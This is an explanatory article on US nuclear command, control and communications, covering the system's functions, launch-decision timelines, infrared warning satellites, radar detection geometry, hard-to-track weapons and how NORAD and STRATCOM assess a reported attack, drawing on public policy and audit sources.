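# Nuclear command, control and communications: how the systems are built and what they do

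## What a nuclear command system does and what it is made of

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, facilities, equipment and links through which a state's leaders direct its nuclear forces. They would use it to learn of an attack, confer about a response and send an order that missile, submarine and bomber crews would accept as genuine. It also has to prevent anyone without authority from using the weapons. Every nuclear-armed state has some form of NC3. The American system is the best documented, so most of the public technical detail describes US practice.

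The United States built its system piece by piece. According to Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, the plan for alerting bomber bases relied on commercial telephone networks and long-range radio until the late 1950s. In 1955 the United States and Canada began building a chain of radars in the far north to warn of Soviet bombers. Two years later the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and those radars could not detect it (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Air Force completed a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and added satellites in the 1970s. Meanwhile, the Air Force and the Navy developed incompatible communications systems, each able to reach only its own service's forces. Larsen compares the result to a "spaghetti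 bowl", though he grants that each part met a real need at the time.

### What the word "communications" adds

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, distinguishes authority over nuclear weapons from the means of exercising it. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the department's 2020 Nuclear Matters Handbook, defines nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. This definition covers who may order what, and through whom. In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons.

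The "communications" in NC3 officially covers whatever makes the authority effective, which is much more than radios. Cortino and Murphy quote the Handbook's glossary, which lists "facilities, equipment, communications, procedures, and personnel". NC3 therefore includes warning satellites, encryption devices, checklists and the technicians who maintain receivers. It excludes guarding weapons and responding to accidents, which the department puts under safety, security and incident response, the other half of what it calls the Nuclear Command and Control System.

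The official purpose also includes ending nuclear operations. If the system stopped working after delivering a launch order, the president could not stop forces that had not yet fired or make them observe a ceasefire.

### The five functions

The department divides the work of NC3 into five functions. It worded them differently in the 2020 Handbook and the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, and later writers use both lists.

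| 2020 wording | 2022 wording | The work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Detection, warning and attack characterization | Collecting and assessing information on hostile and friendly forces; noticing an attack and judging its nature |
| Planning | Adaptive nuclear planning | Preparing options for the use of forces and changing them as events require |
| Decision-making | Decision-making conferencing | Bringing the president, advisers and commanders together to consider a response |
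| Force direction | Receiving and executing presidential orders | Getting an order to fire, or to stop, to the forces and having them carry it out |
| Force management | Enabling the management and direction of forces | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces so that they can act |

The match is close but not exact. The last item in the 2022 list combines management and direction, so it overlaps with the row above it. The 2022 wording is also narrower in places. Situation monitoring, as Cortino and Murphy explain it, includes emerging nuclear powers, reports from field commanders and the condition of a country's own forces, which the phrase "attack characterization" does not suggest. "Adaptive" planning means tailoring options during a crisis, whereas most war plans exist long before one. The 2022 wording therefore seems to shift the emphasis toward the crisis, but the Department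 of Defense still required both kinds of planning in its *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024).

Larsen reduces the five functions to understanding the situation, deciding what to do and doing it. This is a fair summary of a crisis, but it omits how differently the functions run in ordinary times. Staff at a missile base spend every working day on force management, and sensor crews watch continuously, but presidents may serve whole terms without holding a decision conference over a real attack. Cortino and Murphy point out that the functions would overlap in an emergency, because officers would be reconciling conflicting reports while advisers were already conferring.

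### Always and never

The people who run the system have to satisfy two demands at once. Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential order to use a weapon, which specialists call positive control. No weapon may ever fire or detonate by accident or on the order of someone without authority, which is called negative control. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this pair of demands the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan concluded, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that political leaders had asked the US commands to do the impossible.

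Pre-delegation, in which a leader gives subordinates authority in advance for defined circumstances, strengthens positive control but weakens negative control. Suppose an attack kills the president and cuts off the successors before anyone has sent an order. Forces that act only on such an order will do nothing, and an enemy who expects this has a reason to strike the leadership first. If a commander already holds authority for that case, killing the president no longer prevents retaliation. But the commander can now use nuclear weapons on a personal judgement that the defined circumstances have arisen, possibly when radios have failed and reports conflict. President Eisenhower approved such advance authority in the 1950s. A chapter on that precedent in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* treats pre-delegation as something leaders would much prefer to avoid, since they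 approve military action without knowing when or how their subordinates will take it.

Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a higher risk of nuclear use, even if neither side crosses a declared red line. His reason is that the steps that make forces ready also weaken the barriers against unwanted use.

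Some improvements don't require such a trade-off. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, gives the example of "one-point safe" warheads, which are designed to prevent a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off at a single point. This design made accidents less likely and the weapons more effective militarily. The hard choices are much more about readiness and authority than about engineering.

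Positive control is also easier to measure than negative control. Crews can rehearse an order many times and count the failures, but nobody can compile a comparable record of unauthorized launches. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) directs US nuclear operations and leads the NC3 enterprise. In a June 2020 instruction, it treated NC3 as a testable system and gave a figure for the reliability of its command and control procedures (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*).

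Both terms concern authority, not error. A president who orders a strike because of a false alarm has given a valid order, and a system with flawless positive and negative control would carry it out. The Department of Defense recognizes this gap in its 2024 report, which lists "misinformed" launches alongside accidental and unauthorized ones as things its safeguards must prevent.

### Sensors, command posts, links and forces

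The hardware falls into four groups. **Sensors**, chiefly infrared satellites and ground radars, detect missile launches and track the missiles in flight. At **command posts**, staff interpret the data, leaders confer and officers prepare orders. The main posts are the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and STRATCOM's Global Operations Center in Nebraska. Aircraft stand ready to take over if an attack destroys them. **Links** carry data, voices and orders by telephone line, undersea cable, satellite and radio. The **forces** are the missiles, submarines and bombers, with their crews and receivers.

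Some writers exclude the weapons from the command system and count only what connects to them. Including them has the advantage of showing where the chain ends, since an order has no effect until a crew receives it and acts. Larsen notes that size and weight limit how many kinds of radio a bomber or submarine can carry, so engineers cannot always add a backup link.

One machine may also belong to several groups. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, serves as a flying command post and relays orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews. It can also launch land-based missiles if the underground control centers cannot. An inventory that lists the aircraft once therefore understates the effect of losing it.

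Estimates of the number of systems vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that "some estimate" there are 250 ground, space and airborne systems, and Cortino and Murphy write of more than 250 components. In 2019 Larsen gave a figure of up to 160 but warned that it varied with the method of counting, so the difference is poor evidence of growth. The counts do show that no single organization owns a finished network. The Air Force has the largest share, and its Global Strike Command is the point of contact for 68 percent of the nuclear command and control systems, according to testimony reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s*. The ground stations and command posts also depend on civilian utilities for electricity and water, as Larsen points out, and an inventory of military systems would miss that dependence.

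### What each kind of force needs

US strategic forces consist of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and bombers. The people sending the orders face different demands with each.

The 400 ICBMs stand in fixed silos whose positions any adversary can learn. They are on alert every day and their crews can launch them quickly, but an accurate attack could destroy many of them in their silos. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and nobody can call it back. The order to launch these missiles therefore has to be fast and correct the first time.

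A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) on patrol is very hard to find, so its crew can wait before firing. It is also hard to reach, because seawater blocks most radio frequencies. The command system must be able to get an order through to it, even if this is long after an enemy has struck the transmitters ashore. Like ICBMs, the submarine's missiles cannot be recalled after launch. They can arrive sooner than ICBMs if the submarine fires from close to its target, so it is harder to give timely warning of an attack from a hostile submarine near the coast than from a missile field on another continent.

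Bombers need hours to reach their targets, and an attack can catch them on the ground. The United States does not keep them on the same daily alert as ICBMs, so in a crisis it would first have to arm them and get crews to the aircraft. Unlike a missile, a bomber can turn back after takeoff. A president can therefore send bombers up to save them from an incoming strike before deciding whether to use them, provided that the links to the aircraft keep working throughout the flight.

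### Firing during an attack or after it

These differences matter most when sensors report a large attack. Leaders can launch under attack (some writers say "launch on warning"), which means firing after the report but before the warheads arrive. Or they can ride out the attack, which means absorbing the strike and retaliating with whatever survives.

For launch under attack, the command system must finish its work before the incoming missiles arrive. The time left for deciding is their flight time minus the minutes needed to detect and assess the attack, assemble the conference, transmit and check the order, and get the retaliatory missiles clear of their silos. If the flight took thirty minutes and the other steps took fifteen (round numbers, chosen only to show the arithmetic), the president would have fifteen minutes to decide. A launch from a nearby submarine shortens the flight, but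 most of the other steps take just as long. The president would also have to rely on a warning that no warhead has yet landed to confirm, though much of the network would still be intact.

Riding out an attack removes the deadline and with it most of the danger of acting on a false alarm, but it makes the system's job harder in other ways. Someone with legal authority has to be alive and in contact. Staff have to find out what the enemy hit and which of their own forces remain. Orders have to cross a network with gaps, because the department expects some links to work through nuclear effects and others to drop out for minutes to hours. The department therefore maintains a hardened minimum network, the "thin line", in addition to its everyday one. Larsen considers operation after a first strike the most demanding case the system faces.

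The United States prepares for both. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, writes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that the country developed the ability to respond under attack so that no enemy could hope to destroy most of its forces, its command system and even the president first. But he considers the process risky and argues for an option to delay the response. Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up prompt use. They accept that haste makes miscalculation more likely, but argue that an adversary is less inclined to attack if it knows prompt use is an option, and that a president may need that option in an extreme case. Official policy in 2024 fell between these positions. The Department of Defense kept the ability to respond under attack, stated that a credible response did not depend on it,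 and told planners to keep reducing any pressure to use it.

Vulnerable silos are a familiar source of the pressure to launch quickly. Submarines at sea relieve much of that pressure, since they would survive even if every silo were lost. But a surviving submarine is of little use to a president who cannot reach it. Chambers and colleagues observe that fear of losing contact with the forces could itself push a president to order a launch before the warheads land. Their main recommendations therefore include making both the weapons and the command and communications systems survivable, preparing advisers better, and improving warning and damage assessment.

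## Satellites and radars that detect a missile launch

Launch under attack depends on early warning, which the United States gets mainly from infrared satellites and ground radars. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, usually within about a minute of launch, and show where the missile started and roughly where it is heading. The radars detect the missile or its warheads some minutes later and track them precisely enough to predict where each warhead will land. Staff look for agreement between the two before treating an attack as confirmed.

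### How an infrared satellite detects a rocket

A rocket engine expels a plume of very hot gas, much of it water vapor and carbon dioxide. Both gases radiate strongly in narrow infrared bands, especially around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers (visible red light is about 0.7). The plume spreads as the missile climbs into thinner air and can grow far larger than the missile.

Water vapor and carbon dioxide in the air absorb those same wavelengths, which helps a sensor looking down from space. The lower atmosphere absorbs most of the sunlight and heat that the ground sends up in these bands, so the Earth looks dark and a plume above the thick air stands out. The absorption also delays detection by half a minute to a minute, while the missile climbs through the first ten kilometers or so. A sensor that works at wavelengths the air lets through can shorten this delay, and in clear weather it can catch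 an engine igniting on the ground. It also picks up much more clutter, including sunlit clouds, wildfires and gas flares. Software and crews separate a missile from clutter mostly by its behavior, since a rocket accelerates along a smooth path and its brightness changes recognizably as each stage burns out and the next one lights.

Infrared sensors cover the Earth's surface by scanning or staring. A scanning sensor sweeps a line of detectors across the surface. The first US warning satellites did this by spinning six times a minute, so they viewed each point on the visible Earth once every ten seconds and might record a three-minute burn about eighteen times. A staring sensor points a two-dimensional grid of detectors at one area and collects radiation from it continuously, so it can detect dimmer or shorter-burning rockets, but covering a whole hemisphere this way takes a very large number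 of detectors. The current geosynchronous satellites carry a scanning sensor for wide coverage and a staring sensor for selected regions.

Most of the satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, about 35,800 kilometers up, where they circle at the same rate as the Earth turns and so keep the same region in view. Four can cover nearly all the globe, but not the poles. From above the equator, a satellite's line of sight only grazes the surface at 81 degrees latitude. At 70 degrees north, it passes through about five times as much air as a vertical view would. The poor view of the far north is a serious weakness because Russian missile submarines can fire from Arctic waters.

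Sensors in highly elliptical orbits fill that gap. A satellite in such an orbit moves fast near the Earth and slowly far from it. If the far end of a twelve-hour orbit lies above the northern hemisphere, the sensor spends most of each orbit high over the Arctic, and two sensors can take turns covering the region.

### Why the signal stops

An ICBM's engines burn for only the first three to five minutes of its half-hour flight. When they stop, the plume disperses, leaving a warhead a couple of meters long at roughly room temperature. If the plume and warhead radiated as ideal hot bodies, at 2,000 and 300 kelvins, each square meter of the plume would give off about four million times as much energy at a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers as each square meter of the warhead. The plume's surface is also vastly larger. A sensor built to find plumes from geosynchronous orbit therefore loses the missile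 when the engines stop.

By then the satellites have recorded the launch point, the heading and an estimate of the final speed, from which software can calculate a likely impact area. On a 10,000-kilometer flight, misjudging the speed at burnout by one meter per second moves the predicted impact by about six kilometers, and an error of 0.1 percent moves it by more than forty. Many missiles carry several warheads on a small maneuvering stage, which releases them one at a time after the main engines have stopped. The satellites can count launches reliably, but they can't count the warheads or determine which silo or city each one will hit.

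### The US warning satellites

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. The orbits and satellite numbers below come mainly from GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).

| System | Orbit | First launch | Number | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program (DSP) | Geosynchronous | 1970 | More than 20 | Succeeded by SBIRS |
| Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 2011 | 10, including sensors on other satellites | Main warning system |
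| Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | Expected 2027 | 4 | In development |
| Medium-orbit layer | Medium | Expected 2027 | 24 to 36 | In development |
| Low-orbit Tracking Layer | Low | 2023, for demonstration | 154 in the first three operational batches | Operational satellites on order |

The Defense Support Program (DSP) was the first lasting U.S. system of infrared satellites for detecting missile launches. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) provides considerably more data than DSP, and the last of its geosynchronous satellites was launched in August 2022. Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) will have more sensitive sensors but keep the same basic design of a few large satellites in high orbits.

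Its first launch has slipped several times. The Space Force planned it for late 2025, then moved it to March 2026 at the earliest. Program officials blamed development problems and a backlog of launches (Breaking Defense, *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, 2025). By February 2026 the date was May, on a Vulcan rocket (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *ULA Successfully Launches Space Force Mission, Despite Booster Anomaly*). A booster anomaly on another Vulcan mission led the service to suspend all its Vulcan launches, and officials thought the problem could take "many months" to resolve (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Space Force Pauses Vulcan Missions amid Anomaly Investigation*). In mid-2026 an online launch tracker listed the launch for 2027 (OutRocket, *USSF-57*). A summary sponsored by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, still described the satellite as under development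 in November (WFMD, *Next Generation OPIR GEO*, 2026), so it had very probably not launched by then. The first polar sensor should follow in 2028 (BAE Systems, *Sensor system delivered for full assembly of U.S. Space Force satellite*, 2026).

The delay matters because the Department of Defense no longer wants to depend on a handful of satellites. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of NC3 modernization, quotes John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, calling the SBIRS satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". They are few, expensive and easy to find, and China and Russia are both developing anti-satellite weapons. In 2024, the Air Force's acquisition chief described Next-Gen OPIR as a "bridge" to larger numbers of satellites in lower orbits, according to the Congressional Research Service.

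### Moving closer to the Earth

The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building the low-orbit system in batches called tranches. Satellites in the tracking layer carry infrared sensors, and those in the transport layer relay the data by laser. The agency began launching a demonstration batch in April 2023. The first operational batch has 126 transport satellites, 28 tracking satellites and four missile-defense demonstrators, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Development Agency completes successful launch of First Tranche 1 satellite*.

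So far the agency has mostly launched relay satellites. The 21 satellites that Space Systems Command's *U. S. Space Force successfully launches additional Tranche 1 satellites* described in July 2026 carry data links but no warning sensors. The first operational tracking satellites were due to launch on a Vulcan rocket in June 2026. After the pause, OutRocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A* listed one of the five planned launches for the first half of 2027, on a different rocket.

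The agency has nevertheless kept ordering satellites. The second batch has 54 tracking satellites, some of which will carry sensors accurate enough to guide interceptors (ASDNews, *Sierra Space Completes 1st 9 Satellite Structures for the SD*, 2026). The agency has ordered 72 more for launch in fiscal 2029, at about $3.5 billion (Oxford, *SDA expands Tracking Layer satellite awards and related missile defense contracts*, 2026). In July 2026 it ordered another 36 for the Golden Dome missile-defense program, for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026). The first launch of the separate medium-orbit layer was delayed from late 2026 to spring 2027 (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

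A satellite in low orbit can detect much dimmer objects than an identical one in geosynchronous orbit, because the radiation that reaches a sensor falls with the square of the distance. At 1,000 kilometers above a target, it receives about 1,300 times as much radiation. But it moves quickly over the ground and can watch any one area for only about ten minutes. GAO, citing the Congressional Budget Office, equates 72 satellites in low orbit with eight in medium orbit or four in geosynchronous orbit. Each low-orbit satellite lasts about five years, so the agency will have to keep buying replacements for as long as it wants the coverage.

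A processor on the satellite finds a possible missile in the images and produces a two-dimensional track of the object's position, motion and brightness. The satellite sends the track to the ground, either directly or through neighboring satellites. Ground software then combines tracks from several satellites that observed the same object from different angles and computes its path in three dimensions. The agency wants to turn the images into a warning in close to real time, and the plan depends on laser links that work across hundreds of satellites.

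GAO doubts the schedule. It found that the agency had overestimated how ready some of its technology was and had no single schedule for the whole system. Three commands that would use the data, including STRATCOM, told GAO that they did not clearly understand how the agency set requirements or when it would deliver.

The department has certified SBIRS for nuclear command and control, which means it has formally tested whether the system works as intended without adding errors or ambiguity. Hays says new distributed systems are arriving faster than officials can decide how to certify them. He thinks an SBIRS report alone might be enough to wake the president, but asks how much weight anyone should give to lower-quality data from uncertified satellites. Until the department answers that question, the low-orbit layer may add a great deal to missile defense but much less to nuclear decisions.

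### How a radar tracks a warhead

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. An echo from 3,000 kilometers away returns after a fiftieth of a second. The shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and elevation. Unlike an infrared satellite, a radar supplies its own signal, so it can detect a cold warhead. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling a radar's range takes sixteen times the power if nothing else changes. Long-range warning radars are therefore the size of large buildings.

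Modern warning radars are phased arrays, whose flat faces hold thousands of small antennas and never move. A computer steers the beam by making each antenna transmit slightly later than the one beside it, so that the waves reinforce each other in one direction and largely cancel in others. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, a delay of a quarter of a cycle between neighbors tilts the beam by 30 degrees. The computer can change the delays in a tiny fraction of a second, so one face can alternate rapidly between searching for new objects and tracking hundreds of known ones. The radar normally keeps a fence of beams near the horizon and assigns extra pulses to follow anything that crosses it.

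The radar's computer can predict where a warhead will land because, once the warhead has separated and is above the atmosphere, only gravity acts on it. It follows part of an ellipse with the Earth's center at one focus. Six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, determine that ellipse and the warhead's place on it. The computer estimates them from repeated echoes, then calculates where the path meets the ground, allowing for the Earth's rotation. In fifteen minutes, that rotation moves a city at 45 degrees latitude almost 300 kilometers east.

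Each echo improves the prediction. A radar also has an advantage over the satellites because less of the flight remains, so a given error in speed has less time to throw off the prediction. The radar can also count separate objects, although telling a warhead from a decoy or a spent rocket stage is much harder. Most US warning radars use wavelengths of about 70 centimeters, which suit long-range searching but reveal little about an object's shape.

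### What the horizon hides

Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth curves away beneath them. To find how high a missile must be before a radar can detect it, draw a line from the radar along its horizon until it passes over the missile's position. That line, the radius to the radar and the line from the Earth's center up to the missile form a right-angled triangle. If R is the Earth's radius and d is the distance along the ground, the angle at the center is d/R, and the minimum height is

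h = R(sec(d/R) − 1).

If R is 6,371 kilometers and d is 3,000, the angle is 0.471 radians, its secant is 1.122, and h is about 780 kilometers. The missile must be at least 79 kilometers up for a radar to detect it from 1,000 kilometers away, and 1,500 kilometers up from 4,000 kilometers away. An ICBM on an efficient 10,000-kilometer path peaks at about 1,300 kilometers, so even a more powerful radar could not detect it from 4,000 kilometers away.

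Many radars cannot point their beams lower than about three degrees above the horizon, so a missile 3,000 kilometers away must rise to roughly 970 kilometers, rather than 780, before they can detect it.

A missile flying toward a radar comes into view sooner than its distance at launch suggests, because that distance shrinks as the missile climbs. If a radar stands 3,000 kilometers from the launch site, directly under a 10,000-kilometer flight path, the missile would clear the horizon after covering about 900 kilometers, at a height of about 360 kilometers. The United States put warning radars in Greenland and Britain because a radar beside the target would not detect the warhead until about eleven minutes before impact.

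### The radar sites and the gap to the south

Work on the first missile-warning radars began in 1957, at Clear in Alaska, Thule (now Pituffik) in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The three sites cover the shortest routes from Russia, which pass over the Arctic. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the Air Force added phased arrays called PAVE PAWS, on Cape Cod in Massachusetts and at Beale in California, to watch for missiles from submarines off either coast. It has since upgraded all five sites to a common standard, the Upgraded Early Warning Radar, with better signal processing and a second role in missile defense. Most have two faces, which together cover 240 degrees, but Fylingdales has three and covers all 360.

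Two other large radars add to these. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System (PARCS) in North Dakota is left over from Safeguard, an antimissile system of the 1970s. It faces north and tracks objects over the Arctic precisely, which helps staff judge the size and targets of an attack. But it is far south of the sites in Alaska and Greenland, so it detects a missile from Russia later than they do. Cobra Dane stands on Shemya, an island near the western end of the Aleutians. The United States built it to observe Soviet missile tests and objects in space, and now also uses it for missile defense. Its shorter wavelength shows finer detail.

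Smaller radars can operate much closer to a launch site, where the horizon hides less of the missile's flight. The United States has placed transportable AN/TPY-2 radars in Japan, South Korea and Israel, and Navy ships with the Aegis system carry their own radars.

Radar coverage is weakest to the south. The Air Force closed its PAVE PAWS radars at Eldorado in Texas and Robins in Georgia, and moved the Texas equipment to Alaska. Hays argues that this left the country more exposed to missiles from the south. Satellites would still detect the launch, so the gap mainly affects confirmation and tracking. Staff would have an infrared report and a rough impact area, but radar data might arrive very late or not at all.

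### Weapons that are hard to detect or track

Weapons fly at very different heights, which affects how far away a radar can detect them. The figures below, calculated with the horizon formula, assume a radar right beside the target, a smooth Earth and a beam that reaches down to the horizon. The speeds and heights are typical round numbers.

| Weapon | Height when it clears the horizon | Distance from the radar | Time left |
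|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM warhead on a 10,000 km flight | 1,200 km | 3,600 km | 11 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missile on a 2,000 km flight | 230 km | 1,700 km | 10 minutes |
| Fractional-orbit weapon | 150 km | 1,400 km | 3 minutes |
| Glide vehicle at 5 km per second | 50 km | 800 km | Under 3 minutes |
| Cruise missile at 900 km per hour | 100 m | 36 km | Under 2.5 minutes |

**A submarine launch close to shore** is easy to detect, but the flight is short. The plume is bright, and the radars on Cape Cod and at Beale were built to detect such launches. An efficient 2,000-kilometer path takes about twelve minutes and a flatter one takes less, but the satellites still need most of the first minute to detect the launch. Better sensors can recover very little of that time. A submarine firing from the south would also be where radar coverage is thinnest.

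An ordinary rocket carries a glide vehicle up, so satellites detect the launch as they would any other. The vehicle then separates and flies through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, turning as it goes. The usual method of predicting the impact point doesn't work because lift and drag shape the vehicle's path as well as gravity. Ground radars detect it late because it stays low. Staff would know about the launch but might not know the target for much of the flight.

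Friction with the air heats the vehicle and makes it glow in the infrared, though far more faintly than a plume. The need to track that glow is a major reason for placing satellites in low orbit. The Missile Defense Agency launched two prototype satellites on 14 February 2024, along with the last four demonstration satellites of the Tracking Layer, according to Shephard Media's *Australia looks towards space with force restructure, investment and training*. Continuous worldwide tracking will need the operational satellites, each handing over tracking to the next as the target moves out of view.

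**A fractional-orbit weapon** enters a low orbit and fires a braking engine before completing a full circuit. Satellites detect the launch easily, but it looks much like a spacecraft launch. Until the braking engine fires, the weapon's path doesn't meet the ground, so there is no impact point to predict. The weapon can also approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the northern radars. China's tests in July and August 2021 combined a fractional orbit with a glide vehicle, a combination that has the problems of both. Hays cites the tests as a reason to reconsider where the United States puts its radars.

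A cruise missile largely escapes both types of sensor. Its small jet engine gives off a weak infrared signal, although a version launched from a ship or submarine may use a rocket booster for a few seconds. At an altitude of 100 meters, it stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is 36 kilometers away. The big warning radars, whose beams can go no lower than three degrees, would miss it until it was about two kilometers away. Detecting cruise missiles requires other equipment, such as radars on aircraft, which have a more distant horizon, and over-the-horizon radars, which bounce their signals off the upper atmosphere.

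Slower weapons such as cruise missiles leave more time overall. A few cruise missiles could not destroy the ICBM force in a surprise attack, but they could hit command posts, radars or bomber bases with little notice. If the missile-warning system detects no launches, that is therefore good evidence that no ballistic missile attack is under way, but weaker evidence that there is no attack of any kind.

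### Detecting nuclear explosions from GPS satellites

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites carry most of the space sensors of the US Nuclear Detonation Detection System. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up and are spread around the globe, so any given place is in view of several at once.

The satellites' optical sensors detect a nuclear explosion in the air by its double flash. The explosion first gives off an intense burst of light that lasts around a thousandth of a second. The expanding shock wave then heats the air in front of the fireball until it becomes opaque. This hides the hotter gas inside and dims the light. As the shock wave cools, it becomes transparent again, and a longer flash follows. Lightning and sunlight rarely produce this pattern. The timing also indicates the size of the explosion, because the second flash peaks after about 0.04 seconds for one kiloton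 and 0.3 seconds for 100 kilotons.

Other detectors register the radio pulse from a nuclear explosion and its X-rays, which air absorbs close to the ground but which travel freely from an explosion in space. The satellites locate the explosion by reversing the method a phone uses to find its position. Each satellite records exactly when the signal arrives. The signal travels at the speed of light, 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so the differences between arrival times at four or more satellites show where and when the explosion happened.

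Nuclear detonation detectors cannot warn of a launch, but they can remove the doubt about every earlier report, because a nuclear explosion on US territory cannot be a software fault or a misread cloud. In a large attack, submarine-launched missiles could land while ICBMs were still in flight, and a confirmed detonation would then affect how leaders judged the remaining tracks. If the United States rode out the attack, the same data would help staff work out which bases and command posts had been hit, including places they could no longer contact.

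Sensors in orbit cannot observe the flash of a deep underground explosion, and a flash does not show who caused the explosion. Even the double flash can be ambiguous. In September 1979 a Vela satellite, from an earlier US series built to detect nuclear tests, recorded one over the far southern ocean. Many analysts believe it was a secret nuclear test, but a White House panel thought it probably was not.

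Hays considers the detonation detectors a neglected part of the system. They are mounted on satellites used mainly for navigation, and their modernization has fallen behind that of the missile-warning satellites. The Vulcan pause also affected them indirectly because it left the launch plans for the next GPS satellite uncertain.

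## Deciding whether an attack is real

Several groups check a sensor report before it reaches the president as a warning of attack. Crews at the sensor site judge whether the signal comes from a missile. Staff at the Missile Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, compare the report with those from other sensors. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, then judges whether North America is under attack. For an ICBM from Russia, the first judgement is due about four minutes after launch, well before radar can confirm what the satellites detected.

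### Warning, characterization and assessment

All of these people work within the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA). Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, while strategic warning, which usually comes from intelligence, is notice that one may be coming. ITW/AA covers missiles, aircraft and attacks in space, and the Department of Defense tests and certifies its equipment.

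Warning, in the narrow sense, means only that a sensor has detected a launch. Characterization determines how many missiles there are, where they came from and where they are going. Assessment is the judgement of whether North America is under attack. Staff can correctly identify a launch but still misjudge the number of missiles, their origin or destination, or whether North America is under attack.

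In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, to train its crews. US sensors correctly reported a launch, but one missile's "threat fan" included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a declassified record released by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) defines a threat fan as the range of impact points that a missile's direction and path allow. Senior officers conferred for five minutes, until they knew that the missiles had come down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A fan is widest early in the flight, before the engines stop. In January 2022, early readings likewise suggested that a North Korean missile could reach the Aleutian Islands or California, according to CNN's *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could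 hit US*.

### From the sensor site to NORAD

Infrared data from the satellites go to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The crew first distinguishes a launch from aurora, solar glare or interference, then works out whether the missile's position and direction make it a threat. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes these steps from a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, parts of which may be out of date. A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces and allies elsewhere.

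STRATCOM acknowledged in the instruction that the rate of false reports can be adjusted but never brought to zero. A stricter threshold produces fewer false reports but makes crews more likely to miss a real launch. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warnings, since a false alarm may only send troops to shelter. Crews reporting a possible attack on North America must meet a much higher standard.

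Radar crews have little time to rule out satellites and debris. At Beale in California, they had 60 seconds from first detection to send an analysis to the Missile Warning Center, according to Air Combat Command's *Demonstration of a mock missile detection sequence* (2011). In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket stage that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and impact (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). Operators at the coastal radars therefore said how confident they were in the report when they sent the data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985).

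Sensor squadrons now report to US Space Command's missile warning centers and to NORAD's command center, according to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022). Staff there match reports from different sites, phone the crews to confirm what the displays show, and compare the result with intelligence. Satellite reports travel over both a fast everyday link and a slower hardened one, so software deletes the second copy to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

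NORAD's command director tells officers at the Pentagon and STRATCOM whether the launch threatens North America, and NORAD's commander makes the formal assessment. An officer at the Greenland radar says in Stars and Stripes' *Atop the world* that after the radar computes an object's path, "people will determine if we're under attack".

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives the times below for a Russian missile attack. They are estimates, not official limits, made by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command.

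| Time after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Satellites detect the plumes and send data to NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon |
| 4 minutes | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their initial confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 minutes | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 10 to 15 minutes | Ground radars detect the missiles; the teams confirm the attack and update the predicted targets |

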